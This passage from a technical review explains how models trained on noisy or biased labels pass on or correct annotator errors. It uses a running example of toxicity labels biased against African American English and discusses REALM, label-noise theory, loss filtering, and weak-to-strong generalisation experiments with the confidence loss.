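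Other methods record who gave each label. A model can have a shared part that reads the text and a separate output for each annotator that predicts how that person would label it. In the AAE example, the outputs for the annotators who know the dialect would be "harmless", and a platform could rely on those. But such models tend to be worst at predicting the people a vote would overrule. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who often disagreed with the others. The number of labels an annotator had contributed made no significant difference.

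Some researchers model groups of annotators instead. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, which predicted labels better than a majority vote or a separate model for each person. *NUTMEG* (2025) filters out spam and estimates a separate true label for each subgroup, so it allows for both noise and real differences between groups.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, assume instead that there is one true answer and that annotators differ in how reliably they give it. Their method estimates a reliability β between 0 and 1 for each annotator while it trains the student. If P is the student's probability for a label and there are K possible labels, the method assumes that the annotator gives that label with probability

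βP + (1 − β)/K.

The annotator follows the student's prediction with probability β and otherwise guesses at random. This reduces the influence of surprising labels from unreliable annotators. Suppose there are four possible labels and an annotator chooses one that the student gives a 10% probability. If β is 0.9, the label has 78% of the influence on the student that it would have in ordinary training. If β is 0.1, it has only 4%.

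Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM by training a 250-million-parameter model on real toxicity labels for Wikipedia comments, using only the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate annotators. The model reached 73.1% accuracy with REALM, 70.8% with ordinary training on all the separate labels, and 66.6% with training on majority votes.

They also simulated three annotators answering multiple-choice questions, one right 90% of the time and two right 10% of the time. The wrong answers were either random or systematic. In the systematic case, each annotator always missed by a fixed number of options. The researchers call this the hardest case because consistent errors make it harder to tell how unreliable an annotator is. For their largest model, REALM beat ordinary training by 17.3 points with random errors and by 4.8 with systematic ones. The gap shrank because ordinary training did much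 better with systematic errors, while REALM's accuracy was about the same in both cases (64.4% and 65.5%).

This result may be partly an artefact of how the systematic errors were generated. The rule chooses a wrong answer by counting forward from the right one, returning to the first option after the last. With only two or three options, one annotator's "wrong" answer is actually the right one. Nearly all of the drop in REALM's advantage comes from the two question sets with that few options. On the other three, its average advantage was 7.4 points with random errors and 6.9 with systematic ones.

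Unlike a bias against AAE, the simulated errors did not depend on a question's content. REALM gives each annotator a single reliability for all content. If 5% of posts are in AAE and an annotator mislabels 30% of those but nothing else, that annotator is right 98.5% of the time. REALM would rate the annotator as almost completely reliable, including on AAE. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest letting reliability vary with content but leave this to future work.

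It is also unclear what REALM would do if most annotators shared the bias. In the simulation with two-option questions and random errors, each question had a label from only one annotator, and most labels were wrong because two of the three annotators were bad. Ordinary training scored 26% and REALM 76%. Since the labels favoured the wrong answers, the student probably knew many of the right ones from pretraining. Relying on pretraining could backfire with AAE, because most of the language models tested as annotators also rated AAE texts as more toxic. A trainer would then need some labels from people whose judgement of AAE is already trusted, and these take time and money to collect.

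## Why does training average out random errors but learn patterned ones?

During training, each label shifts the student's predictions slightly towards that label. If annotators mislabel harmless posts by accident, most similar posts still have the right label, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. But if they mislabel nearly every harmless post that contains a certain word, most of the labels on those posts push the student towards the same mistake.

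### The bar for marking a post as toxic

The earlier formula for errors that differ by group assumed that annotators never miss a toxic post. To allow for misses, let h be the probability that a post with a given wording is truly toxic. It can lie between 0 and 1 because the same words may be a joke between friends or an insult to a stranger. Let a be the share of a group's harmless posts that annotators wrongly mark as toxic, and b the share of its toxic posts that they miss. Adding the correctly labelled toxic posts, (1 − b)h, to the wrongly labelled harmless ones, a(1 − h), gives

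P(label "toxic") = a + (1 − a − b)h.

An ideal student, which learns this probability exactly, again marks a post as toxic when it is at least one half. Solving for h gives the bar that a post has to reach:

h ≥ (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b).

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved this result for error rates that add up to less than 1. With no errors, the bar is 0.5. If b is 0.05 for all posts, but a is 0.30 for posts in African American English (AAE) and 0.10 for other posts, the bar falls to 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31, for AAE posts and to 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, for the others.

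| True probability of being toxic | AAE posts labelled toxic | Other posts labelled toxic | Ideal student marks as toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 31% | 12% | neither |
| 40% | 56% | 44% | AAE posts only |
| 60% | 69% | 61% | both |
| 98% | 94% | 93% | both |

The student corrects the annotators on clear-cut posts. The annotators mark nearly a third of the plainly harmless AAE posts as toxic, while the student marks none. But the student still treats the groups differently when h is between 0.31 and 0.47.

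The remaining gap depends on how many posts are ambiguous. Suppose that in both groups, a fifth of posts are ambiguous, with a 40% probability of being toxic, and the rest have a 2% probability. The student then marks 13% of harmless AAE posts as toxic and no harmless posts from the other group, so the false positive rate gap falls from 20 points in the labels to 13. If half of the posts are ambiguous, the gap rises to 38 points. Even an ideal student can therefore amplify a bias, because it marks all of the harmless ambiguous AAE posts as toxic, whereas the annotators mark only some of them.

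If a is 0.55, the bar falls below zero, and the student marks every post in the group as toxic.

The bar moves because the two kinds of error occur at different rates, not because there are many errors. If annotators made each kind of error 30% of the time, they would make more mistakes than in the AAE example, but the bar would stay at 0.5. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that equal error rates below one half bring every label probability closer to 0.5 without moving any across it.

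A trainer who knew a and b could undo the shift by requiring a label probability of 0.625 for AAE posts and 0.525 for others, which corresponds to h = 0.5 in both groups. But *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that if the error rates are unknown, noisy labels usually don't provide enough information to identify the correct decision rule.

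### When errors cluster on one word

The derivation assumes that errors are random within each group, so that every harmless AAE post has the same 30% chance of a toxic label. It also assumes that the student has plenty of data, can recognise the dialect and knows nothing beyond the labels, unlike the pretrained students in weak-to-strong experiments. The assumption of random errors is the least realistic.

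Suppose annotators mark 300 of 1,000 plainly harmless AAE posts as toxic, but their errors depend on one reclaimed word. They mark 225 of the 250 posts containing the word as toxic, and 75 of the other 750. The overall error rate is still 30%, but it is 90% for posts with the word and 10% for the rest. An ideal student marks all 250 posts with the word as toxic and none of the others. If the annotators' errors had been spread evenly, it would have marked none of the 1,000 as toxic.

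Suppose the annotators also randomly mark 100 of 1,000 plainly harmless posts from other writers. The student marks none of these, so the gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points in the labels to 25 in the student's output. The student has corrected all the random errors but extended the patterned error to the 25 posts that the annotators got right.

The error rate for each kind of post therefore matters, not the group's average. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) states more generally that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones if, for every input, the most probable true label remains the most probable noisy label.

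Error rates can vary between posts without breaking this condition. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that if errors depend on a post's content but not on its true label, a method that converges to the best classifier for the noisy labels also converges to the best one for the true labels. The error rate must stay below one half for every post. Annotators who are biased against a dialect make errors that do depend on the true label, because they mislabel harmless posts much more often than toxic ones. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that when errors can depend on both content and true label, learning from noisy labels alone is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

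### Experiments with random errors

Students in experiments can average out much of the random error in their labels, despite limited data and imperfect training. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues took correctly labelled pictures of handwritten digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled pictures for each one. With 100 added, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10 by chance. A small neural network trained on them still recognised 91% of new digits.

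They also made some wrong labels more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. This fits the theory, since the right label only needs to be the most common of the ten. The noise never depended on the picture, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors tied to a visible cue. More noise also required more data. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, and 10,000 with fifty.

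Language models average out random errors less reliably than the theory suggests. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained three older models to tell positive reviews from negative ones after flipping some of the labels at random. An ideal student would be unaffected by any flip rate below 50%.

| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
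| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (500 million) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

The largest model held up best with 40% of labels flipped, but the smallest beat the middle one, so size alone doesn't explain the results. They are also erratic. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with correct labels, so small differences in the table mean little.

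Random noise in pretraining text does even less harm. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pretrained GPT-2-sized models on data containing up to 20% random gibberish, which raised the models' prediction loss on clean text by only about 1%. But gibberish is an easy case because it looks nothing like real text, so it doesn't give the model wrong answers about real sentences.

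### Experiments with human and model errors

People's errors are harder to average out than random ones. Wei and colleagues found that, for three of the hundred classes in their image collection (pine trees, shrews and streetcars), the workers' most common label was wrong. A student that averaged those labels perfectly would learn the wrong answer for all three classes.

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, compared real and simulated errors in named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. They took 5,885 news sentences with carefully corrected labels and collected six flawed sets of labels. For each set, they built a simulated version that confused the classes at the same rates but placed the errors at random. They trained the same pretrained language model on each real and simulated set and tested it on correct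 labels. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed names and false ones.

| Source of the labels | Real errors | Simulated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowdworkers, using the correct label if anyone gave it | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Crowdworkers, majority vote | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Automatic matching with databases of names | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Automatic rules and other weak sources | 65.9 | 63.1 |
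| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| Average | 74.4 | 76.9 |

The model scored 94.0 when it trained on the correct labels. In the clearest comparison, about 5.5% of the experts' labels were wrong, and training on them lowered the score by 4.2 points, while a similar share of simulated errors lowered it by 0.3. Real errors did more damage in five of the six sets, even though the simulated versions all contained slightly more errors. The exception was the set labeled by automatic rules.

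GPT-3.5 produced the most errors and the largest difference between real and simulated ones. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) likewise describes language models' errors as more dependent on context than synthetic noise. A student can learn such errors. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a student trained on a language model's labels, and both labelled the same test sentences. About 79% of the names the student missed were in places where the language model had also made an error. The overlap was 81% for names given the wrong boundaries but only 55% for names given the wrong type. This suggests that the student inherited some kinds of error more than others, although part of the overlap probably comes from names that are difficult for any model.

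A better student may have less of an advantage when errors follow a pattern. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* compares a pretrained classifier with a much simpler one that counts words and letter sequences. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered the simple classifier's score by 6.9 points and the pretrained one's by 3.4. Flipping 20% to an easily confused class lowered their scores by 10.1 and 7.4 points. In these single runs, the pretrained classifier lost about half as much as the simple one from random errors, but about three-quarters as much from patterned ones.

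The same distinction appears when a model learns from rewards instead of copying labels. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random errors in checking a model's answers shrink the useful part of the reward by the factor 1 − a − b from the derivation above. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested random and patterned errors by training two language models on arithmetic. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker instead rewarded any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to almost zero.

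### Memorisation and early stopping

An ideal student learns only how likely each label is for a given input, but a large network can also memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. How soon it memorises the wrong labels depends on the kind of error.

In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) randomly corrupted up to half of the labels in a named entity task and trained BERT on them. They found three phases of training. At first, BERT quickly learned general patterns. Its performance then levelled off for several passes through the data, during which it ignored the wrong labels. Finally, it memorised the wrong labels, and its performance on new text fell.

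Models learn general patterns first because each one improves predictions on many examples, while memorising a random error improves only one. A trainer can therefore use early stopping, which means ending training before the model memorises the errors. When 30% of labels were randomly wrong, BERT's performance in the middle phase of training, before it memorised the errors, was only 0.9% lower than with correct labels. A network of the same design without pretraining had no such phase, so pretraining seems to help a student resist random errors.

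Models learn patterned errors so early that there is little time to stop training first. Merdjanovska and colleagues trained models for 100 passes over the data. Models trained on simulated errors at first matched the correct labels better than the flawed ones they were learning from, while models trained on real errors matched the flawed labels better from the start. Wei and colleagues similarly found that image classifiers memorised human errors more readily than synthetic ones.

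"Memorisation" is a slightly misleading word for learning patterned errors, because the model will repeat them on new examples. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) showed this in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, using a model that labelled words in tweets as nouns, verbs and so on. They corrupted up to 20% of the labels, either at random or with wrong answers that human annotators had given. True accuracy stayed high with random errors but fell steadily with human ones. When the test labels contained the same kinds of human error, the model's accuracy appeared to rise as its true accuracy fell, so a trainer who had only the flawed labels would have thought the model was improving.

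Even stopping training at the best moment helps very little with real errors. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the correct test labels to choose that moment, which no trainer could do in practice. This raised the average score across the six flawed sets from 74.4 to 75.1. Training only on the sentences whose labels were all correct raised it to 84.7, although this also required knowing which labels were wrong.

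### Why filters can remove the correct labels

Some methods try to find wrong labels by looking for examples with a high loss. The loss measures how much a label conflicts with the student's prediction, and is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gives that label.

Removing the examples with high loss works well for random errors. If annotators mislabel 30% of harmless posts at random, an ideal student gives every harmless post a 30% probability of being labelled toxic. A wrong label then has a loss of 1.20 and a correct one has a loss of 0.36, so removing the high-loss examples removes the errors. Tänzer and colleagues used a simple method of this kind to separate random errors from correct labels, and it scored above 90% on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms.

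But the same filter makes the mistake worse for the 250 harmless posts with the reclaimed word. Annotators marked 225 of them as toxic, so the student gives each post a 90% probability of being labeled toxic. The wrong labels then have a loss of 0.11, and the correct ones have a loss of 2.30. The filter drops high-loss examples, so it discards the 25 correct labels and keeps the 225 wrong ones. The correct labels may well have come from the few annotators who knew the dialect.

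A filter can also discard correct labels because they are rare. Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT needed about 25 example sentences for a class of names before it recognised any of them, and about 100 before its performance levelled off. Until then, correct labels for that class conflict with the model's predictions just as errors do. The study covered rare classes rather than minority groups of writers, but a filter could discard correct labels on harmless posts in a rare dialect for the same reason.

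Human errors are hard to detect by loss even in ordinary data. In Chong and colleagues' experiments, random errors had distinctively high losses, but the losses of human errors overlapped heavily with those of correct labels. They also asked workers to recheck 1,310 movie reviews that Confident Learning, a popular filter, had flagged as mislabelled. The workers judged the original label correct for 769 of them, so deleting them all would have removed more correct labels than wrong ones.

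Losses from pretrained models still found real errors more accurately than earlier methods did. This makes them useful for choosing which labels to recheck by hand, as long as nobody deletes the examples automatically. For AAE posts, people should also recheck some low-loss examples, because the patterned errors are likely to be among them.

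## What do stronger students do with a weaker supervisor's patterned errors?

A student that learns only from its supervisor's labels cannot distinguish a patterned error from a fact about the task. A pretrained student has a second source of information, because its pretraining may favour the right answer when the label is wrong. Weak-to-strong experiments show whether the labels or the pretraining has more influence in these cases.

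### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models as stand-ins for people. For each task, they split the examples in half and trained a small model on the true labels of one half. The small model labelled the other half, and a larger model trained on those labels. The small models' errors in these runs came from their limited ability, and the researchers planted none.

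The tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles, and the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which records people's choices of the better of two replies. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied a lot between tasks.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language questions | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
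| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and up to 0.4 or more when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

The "true" labels in the preference task are people's choices. If those people favoured long or flattering replies, a student that did the same would count as correct. The experiment therefore tests whether a student corrects a small model's errors in predicting human choices, not whether it corrects human bias.

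### How much students copy

One way to detect copying is to measure how often the student and supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a perfect student would agree with it on exactly 70%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

To see what this implies for yes-or-no questions, let s be the supervisor's accuracy, e the share of its errors that the student repeats, and m the share of its correct answers that the student gets wrong. Then

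agreement = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)e.

Agreement is higher than s only if (1 − s)e is larger than sm, meaning the student repeats more of the supervisor's errors than it adds of its own. Suppose the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and the student repeats 180 of its 300 errors and adds 35 new ones. The student is right on 78.5% of questions, compared with the supervisor's 70%, but still agrees with the supervisor on 84.5%. A student with the same accuracy but errors unrelated to the supervisor's would agree with it on only 61%.

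Some shared errors may come from questions that are hard for both models, so changes in the student's accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's errors and applying them to new examples, rather than memorising individual labels.

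On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires true labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the supervisor gave a PGR about 10 points below that best result. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports a similar pattern in a simulation, where students with a good starting point quickly beat the supervisor and then slowly drifted back towards its error level.

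Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor less often, and that the drop was clearest on examples the supervisor got wrong. This is surprising because larger models have more capacity to fit any set of labels, including wrong ones. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting smaller models' errors when training data are limited.

A student that avoids its supervisor's error on a yes-or-no question must be right, but in chess it can reject a bad move and choose another bad one. Larger chess students also agreed less with their supervisors, but they recovered less of the performance gap. Some students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no training on the puzzles.

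A student's internal features can also contain correct information that its answers don't show. On some of the language tasks, the researchers trained students on weak labels and then fitted a linear classifier to their features, using true labels. The classifier scored 78% on average, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the features of the model before that training, and 82% for a model fully trained on true labels. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the features, even though the students' answers repeated many of the labels' errors.

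### Same accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested patterned errors most directly in an appendix, where they kept the accuracy of the labels fixed and changed which ones were wrong. In another version of the linear-classifier experiment described earlier, they added random errors to labels from a supervisor whose errors the student could reproduce. The student removed the random errors but kept the patterned ones, so its accuracy was roughly that of the original supervisor.

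They then fine-tuned full language models on six sets of labels for each task. One set came from a real weak model. For the others, the researchers started with true labels and flipped enough of them to match the weak model's accuracy:

- random examples
- the longest texts
- the shortest texts
- the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the examples which that model got right with the most confidence

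PGR varied widely between these sets, even on the same task. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when the errors came from a real weak model, students often improved at first and later began to copy them. They began copying much sooner when the errors fell on the longest texts.

Length is a surface cue, so this condition is the most like a bias against a word or a dialect. But the tasks had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so flipping the labels on long texts produced errors in both directions. A student could copy those errors only by reversing its usual answer whenever a text was long. A bias that always errs towards "toxic" is a simpler rule and may be even easier to learn.

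Patterned errors sometimes do less damage than random ones, though. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, used a medical image model, BiomedCLIP, to label three sets of images and compared how its errors and random errors at the same rate affected students. They measured the students by AUC, the probability that a student ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. BiomedCLIP's errors lowered AUC by 0.09 to 0.11 more than random errors did on tissue slides, and by 0.08 to 0.20 more on skin images. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, they lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04 less. BiomedCLIP mostly separated normal from abnormal X-rays, and this coarse distinction carried some information about each disease.

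Student size made almost no difference on the tissue slides. Six students with 8 million to 89 million parameters reached AUCs between 0.841 and 0.865 when BiomedCLIP supplied nearly all their labels. This suggests that extra parameters alone do not protect a student from its supervisor's errors. However, this was not a weak-to-strong experiment, because the students were all smaller than BiomedCLIP, which has about 400 million parameters.

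Burns and colleagues also made copying the supervisor trivial by adding to every question a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's own. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, so the students did no better than their supervisors. This test is extreme, since real text doesn't come with the annotator's answer attached, but it shows that a strong student's advantage can vanish when the supervisor's answer is easier to predict than the right one.

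### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's own predictions. Let f be the student's probability for "yes", w the supervisor's probability, and f̂ the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The confidence loss is

L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂).

CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how far a prediction is from its target. The formula is equivalent to ordinary training towards a blended target, (1 − α)w + αf̂. Suppose the supervisor gives a harmless post a 90% probability of being toxic (w = 0.9), while the student gives it 30%, which rounds to 0 (f̂ = 0). Training on the supervisor's label alone raises the student's estimate towards 90%. With α at 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or 22.5%, so training lowers the student's estimate, moving it further from the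 supervisor's label.

The weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the others, over the first fifth of training. The student therefore learns what the task is from the supervisor before its own predictions are given weight.

For the smallest supervisor and largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It worked mainly by making students repeat fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the supervisor's labels, even though it had trained only on those labels. But the loss slightly hurt smaller students. Even with the loss, students that saw the supervisor's answer in every question had an average PGR of only 0.046 ± 0.108, so the true value could be zero.

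The research group EleutherAI tried the method with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but its average benefit was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The original experiments had not found a large benefit at this scale either. EleutherAI also tried removing the 10% of examples whose labels conflicted most with a simple classifier built on the student's features, but this did worse than ordinary training.

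The confidence loss reinforces whatever the student predicts, right or wrong. If pretraining has left a student prone to rating African American English (AAE) as toxic, and annotators who know the dialect label the posts as harmless, the loss could push the student away from the better labels. The loss also depends on a cut-off for rounding the student's predictions, which Burns and colleagues set so that half of each batch rounds to "yes", because their tasks were balanced. For unbalanced data, they recommend taking the share of "yes" labels from the supervisor's predictions, but that share would be too high if the supervisor marks too many posts as toxic.

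Later methods try to use the supervisor's labels more selectively. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the student's own labels only for questions the student can probably answer correctly. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes a small network that uses a model's internal activations to estimate which of the supervisor's labels are right. Liu and colleagues first train the student on all the supervisor's labels, then retrain it only on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement less than usual.

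Liu and colleagues tested their method on images in which the background or another irrelevant feature usually matched the label, such as water birds on water. The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. But in one of the two main settings, where the supervisor had learned from skewed data, selecting confident examples tended to discard the unusual ones, such as water birds on land. A method like this could raise overall accuracy while giving the student fewer examples of the group that most needs correcting.

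### Would human errors be easier to copy?

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision. Two rules can explain a set of human labels: "say what is true" and "say what the annotator would say". Both fit the correct labels, but only the second also fits the errors, so with enough data it fits better. Alignment researchers call a student that learns the second rule a "human simulator".

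Whether a student learns this rule depends partly on how easy the rule is to learn. Pretraining did not teach the students in these experiments to imitate small language models, so they had learned little about the errors such models make. But pretraining on human text teaches a model a lot about how people react, including their prejudices and misunderstandings, so an annotator's habit of reading AAE as hostile may be easy for a student to predict. If so, the finding that larger students copy less might not hold for human supervisors, and could even reverse, because larger models are generally better at predicting what people write.

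The experiments may also have made the right answers unusually easy for the students to find. Many of the questions resemble material on the internet, so the students had probably seen similar questions with correct answers during pretraining. To check this, the researchers used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to supervise classifiers built on DINO models, which were pretrained on images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, while the two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. A student can therefore beat its supervisor without having seen the answers during pretraining. This test doesn't address the worry about students copying people, because the supervisor was still a model.

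Burns and colleagues, EleutherAI, and Liu and colleagues all used models as supervisors. Burns and colleagues left human supervisors to future work, and suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children label the data. No experiment of this kind appears to have tested whether stronger students copy people's biases less than weaker students do.

### Wrong labels in a prompt

Some evidence suggests instead that larger models follow wrong labels more closely. In-context learning means giving a model a few labelled examples in its prompt and having it label a new one, without changing its parameters. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels of the examples on six tasks, including hate speech detection. With every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly gave the flipped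 answers. Small models hardly changed their answers.

Size was not the only factor. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing, while Google's PaLM models went as low as 31%. PaLM versions with instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, did not fall below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored the ability to follow flipped labels by training models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped labels on about 52% of film reviews, roughly the same as guessing.

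Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, offer an explanation based on a simplified transformer that learns to predict numbers. A small model uses only the r most important features of the input, while a larger one uses r′ of them. If the answer depends only on features that both models use, the larger model's extra error is approximately

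(r′ − r)(S + σ²) / M,

where S is the strength of the real signal, σ² is the variance of the label noise and M is the number of examples in the prompt. The additional features carry no useful information here, but they give noise more ways to affect the prediction. With 16 examples, a noise variance of 1 and 30 additional features, label noise adds about 1.9 to the larger model's error. With 1,600 examples it adds only 0.019.

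Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on five language tasks, and the larger ones again lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. Their formula covers only random noise, which averages out as examples accumulate. It explains why large models are sensitive to errors in a short prompt, but it doesn't predict what they will do with thousands of labels that share a bias.

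It is also debatable whether following flipped labels is a mistake. If every positive review in a prompt is labelled "negative", the person who wrote the prompt may want the words swapped, and a capable model should notice. Results differ with realistic errors. When Burns and colleagues put five examples labelled by a weak model in the prompt, small students did poorly, but the largest did at least as well as with ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels.

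The two sets of results are compatible if whether stronger students copy errors depends on how simple the errors are compared with the right answers. "Reverse every label" is a very simple rule, and larger models pick it up faster. A small model's mistakes on science questions follow no such rule, and a larger model can often answer the questions correctly. If so, a bias tied to one reclaimed word would be closer to the flipped labels, and stronger students might learn it readily. The rapid copying of errors on long texts supports this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly with dialect.

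### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

A student can correct an error only if something in its own training favours a different answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how similar supervisors and students were before training. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

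similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 68% of them if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 84%, that is 16 points more than expected, out of a possible 32, so their similarity is 0.5. The full version of this measure uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

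Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks from the original experiments, using the confidence loss. Students improved most on tasks where they were least similar to their supervisor (r = −0.85). Controlling for differences in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. The researchers could not show that similarity causes the smaller gains, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

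On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, students trained on their labels 82.5%, and students trained on true labels 86.3%, which gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues separately examined test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student could get right after training on true labels. Although the training method was designed to prevent copying, students trained on the supervisor's labels repeated its error on 28.1% of these questions and answered the other 71.9% correctly.

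Shared mistakes may become a bigger problem as supervisors improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two difficult sets of questions and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This matters for toxicity labels because most language models seem to share a bias against AAE. If one such model labels posts for another, the student's pretraining may reinforce the bias in the labels.

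A student can learn more from a supervisor whose knowledge differs from its own. Students trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and students trained on true labels got wrong. They had learned something from the supervisor that they had not learned in pretraining. Annotators who know AAE could similarly help a student that misreads it, though the 42% rate suggests that the student would still often misread it.

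## Which errors does the theory say a student will pass on?

In the weak-to-strong experiments, students dropped some of their supervisors' errors and copied others. Several mathematical models explain when each happens. The students in these models are much simpler than a language model, so one can work out exactly which errors survive training.

### When a mistake is hard to fit

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) starts with a supervisor that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appears more often. This rule always gives the same review the same label, so none of its errors are random.

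A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly. It gives "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word no weight, so it repeats all of the rule's mistakes. A student that uses features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places texts with similar meanings close together, can't isolate the two words so easily. To label a scathing review positive because it contains "incredible", it would also have to label similar reviews positive, and the rule correctly labelled most of those negative. In general, a student corrects a mistake when it can't fit that mistake without getting similar examples wrong that the supervisor got right.

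To state this formally, take all the posts with the same true label, such as harmless posts. Let α be the share that the supervisor mislabels, which must be below one half. Each post has neighbours, such as its paraphrases. The posts satisfy the expansion condition with constant c if, for every large enough set U of correctly labelled posts that a student could get right,

share of mislabelled posts with a neighbour in U > c × share of correctly labelled posts in U.

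The student must also be robust, meaning that it gives neighbours the same label.

Suppose annotators mislabel 300 of 1,000 harmless posts, and c is 0.8. A robust student gets 665 of the 700 correctly labelled posts right, or 95%. At least 76% of the mislabelled posts (0.8 × 95%), or 228, have a neighbour among those 665. Since the student gives neighbours the same label, it gets these 228 right as well. It makes at most 107 errors (35 on the correctly labelled posts and up to 72 on the mislabelled ones), compared with the annotators' 300.

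Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't require knowing which correctly labelled posts the student gets right. It uses the share of labels on which the student disagrees with its supervisor. For a fully robust student,

error rate ≤ disagreement rate + α(1 − 1.5c).

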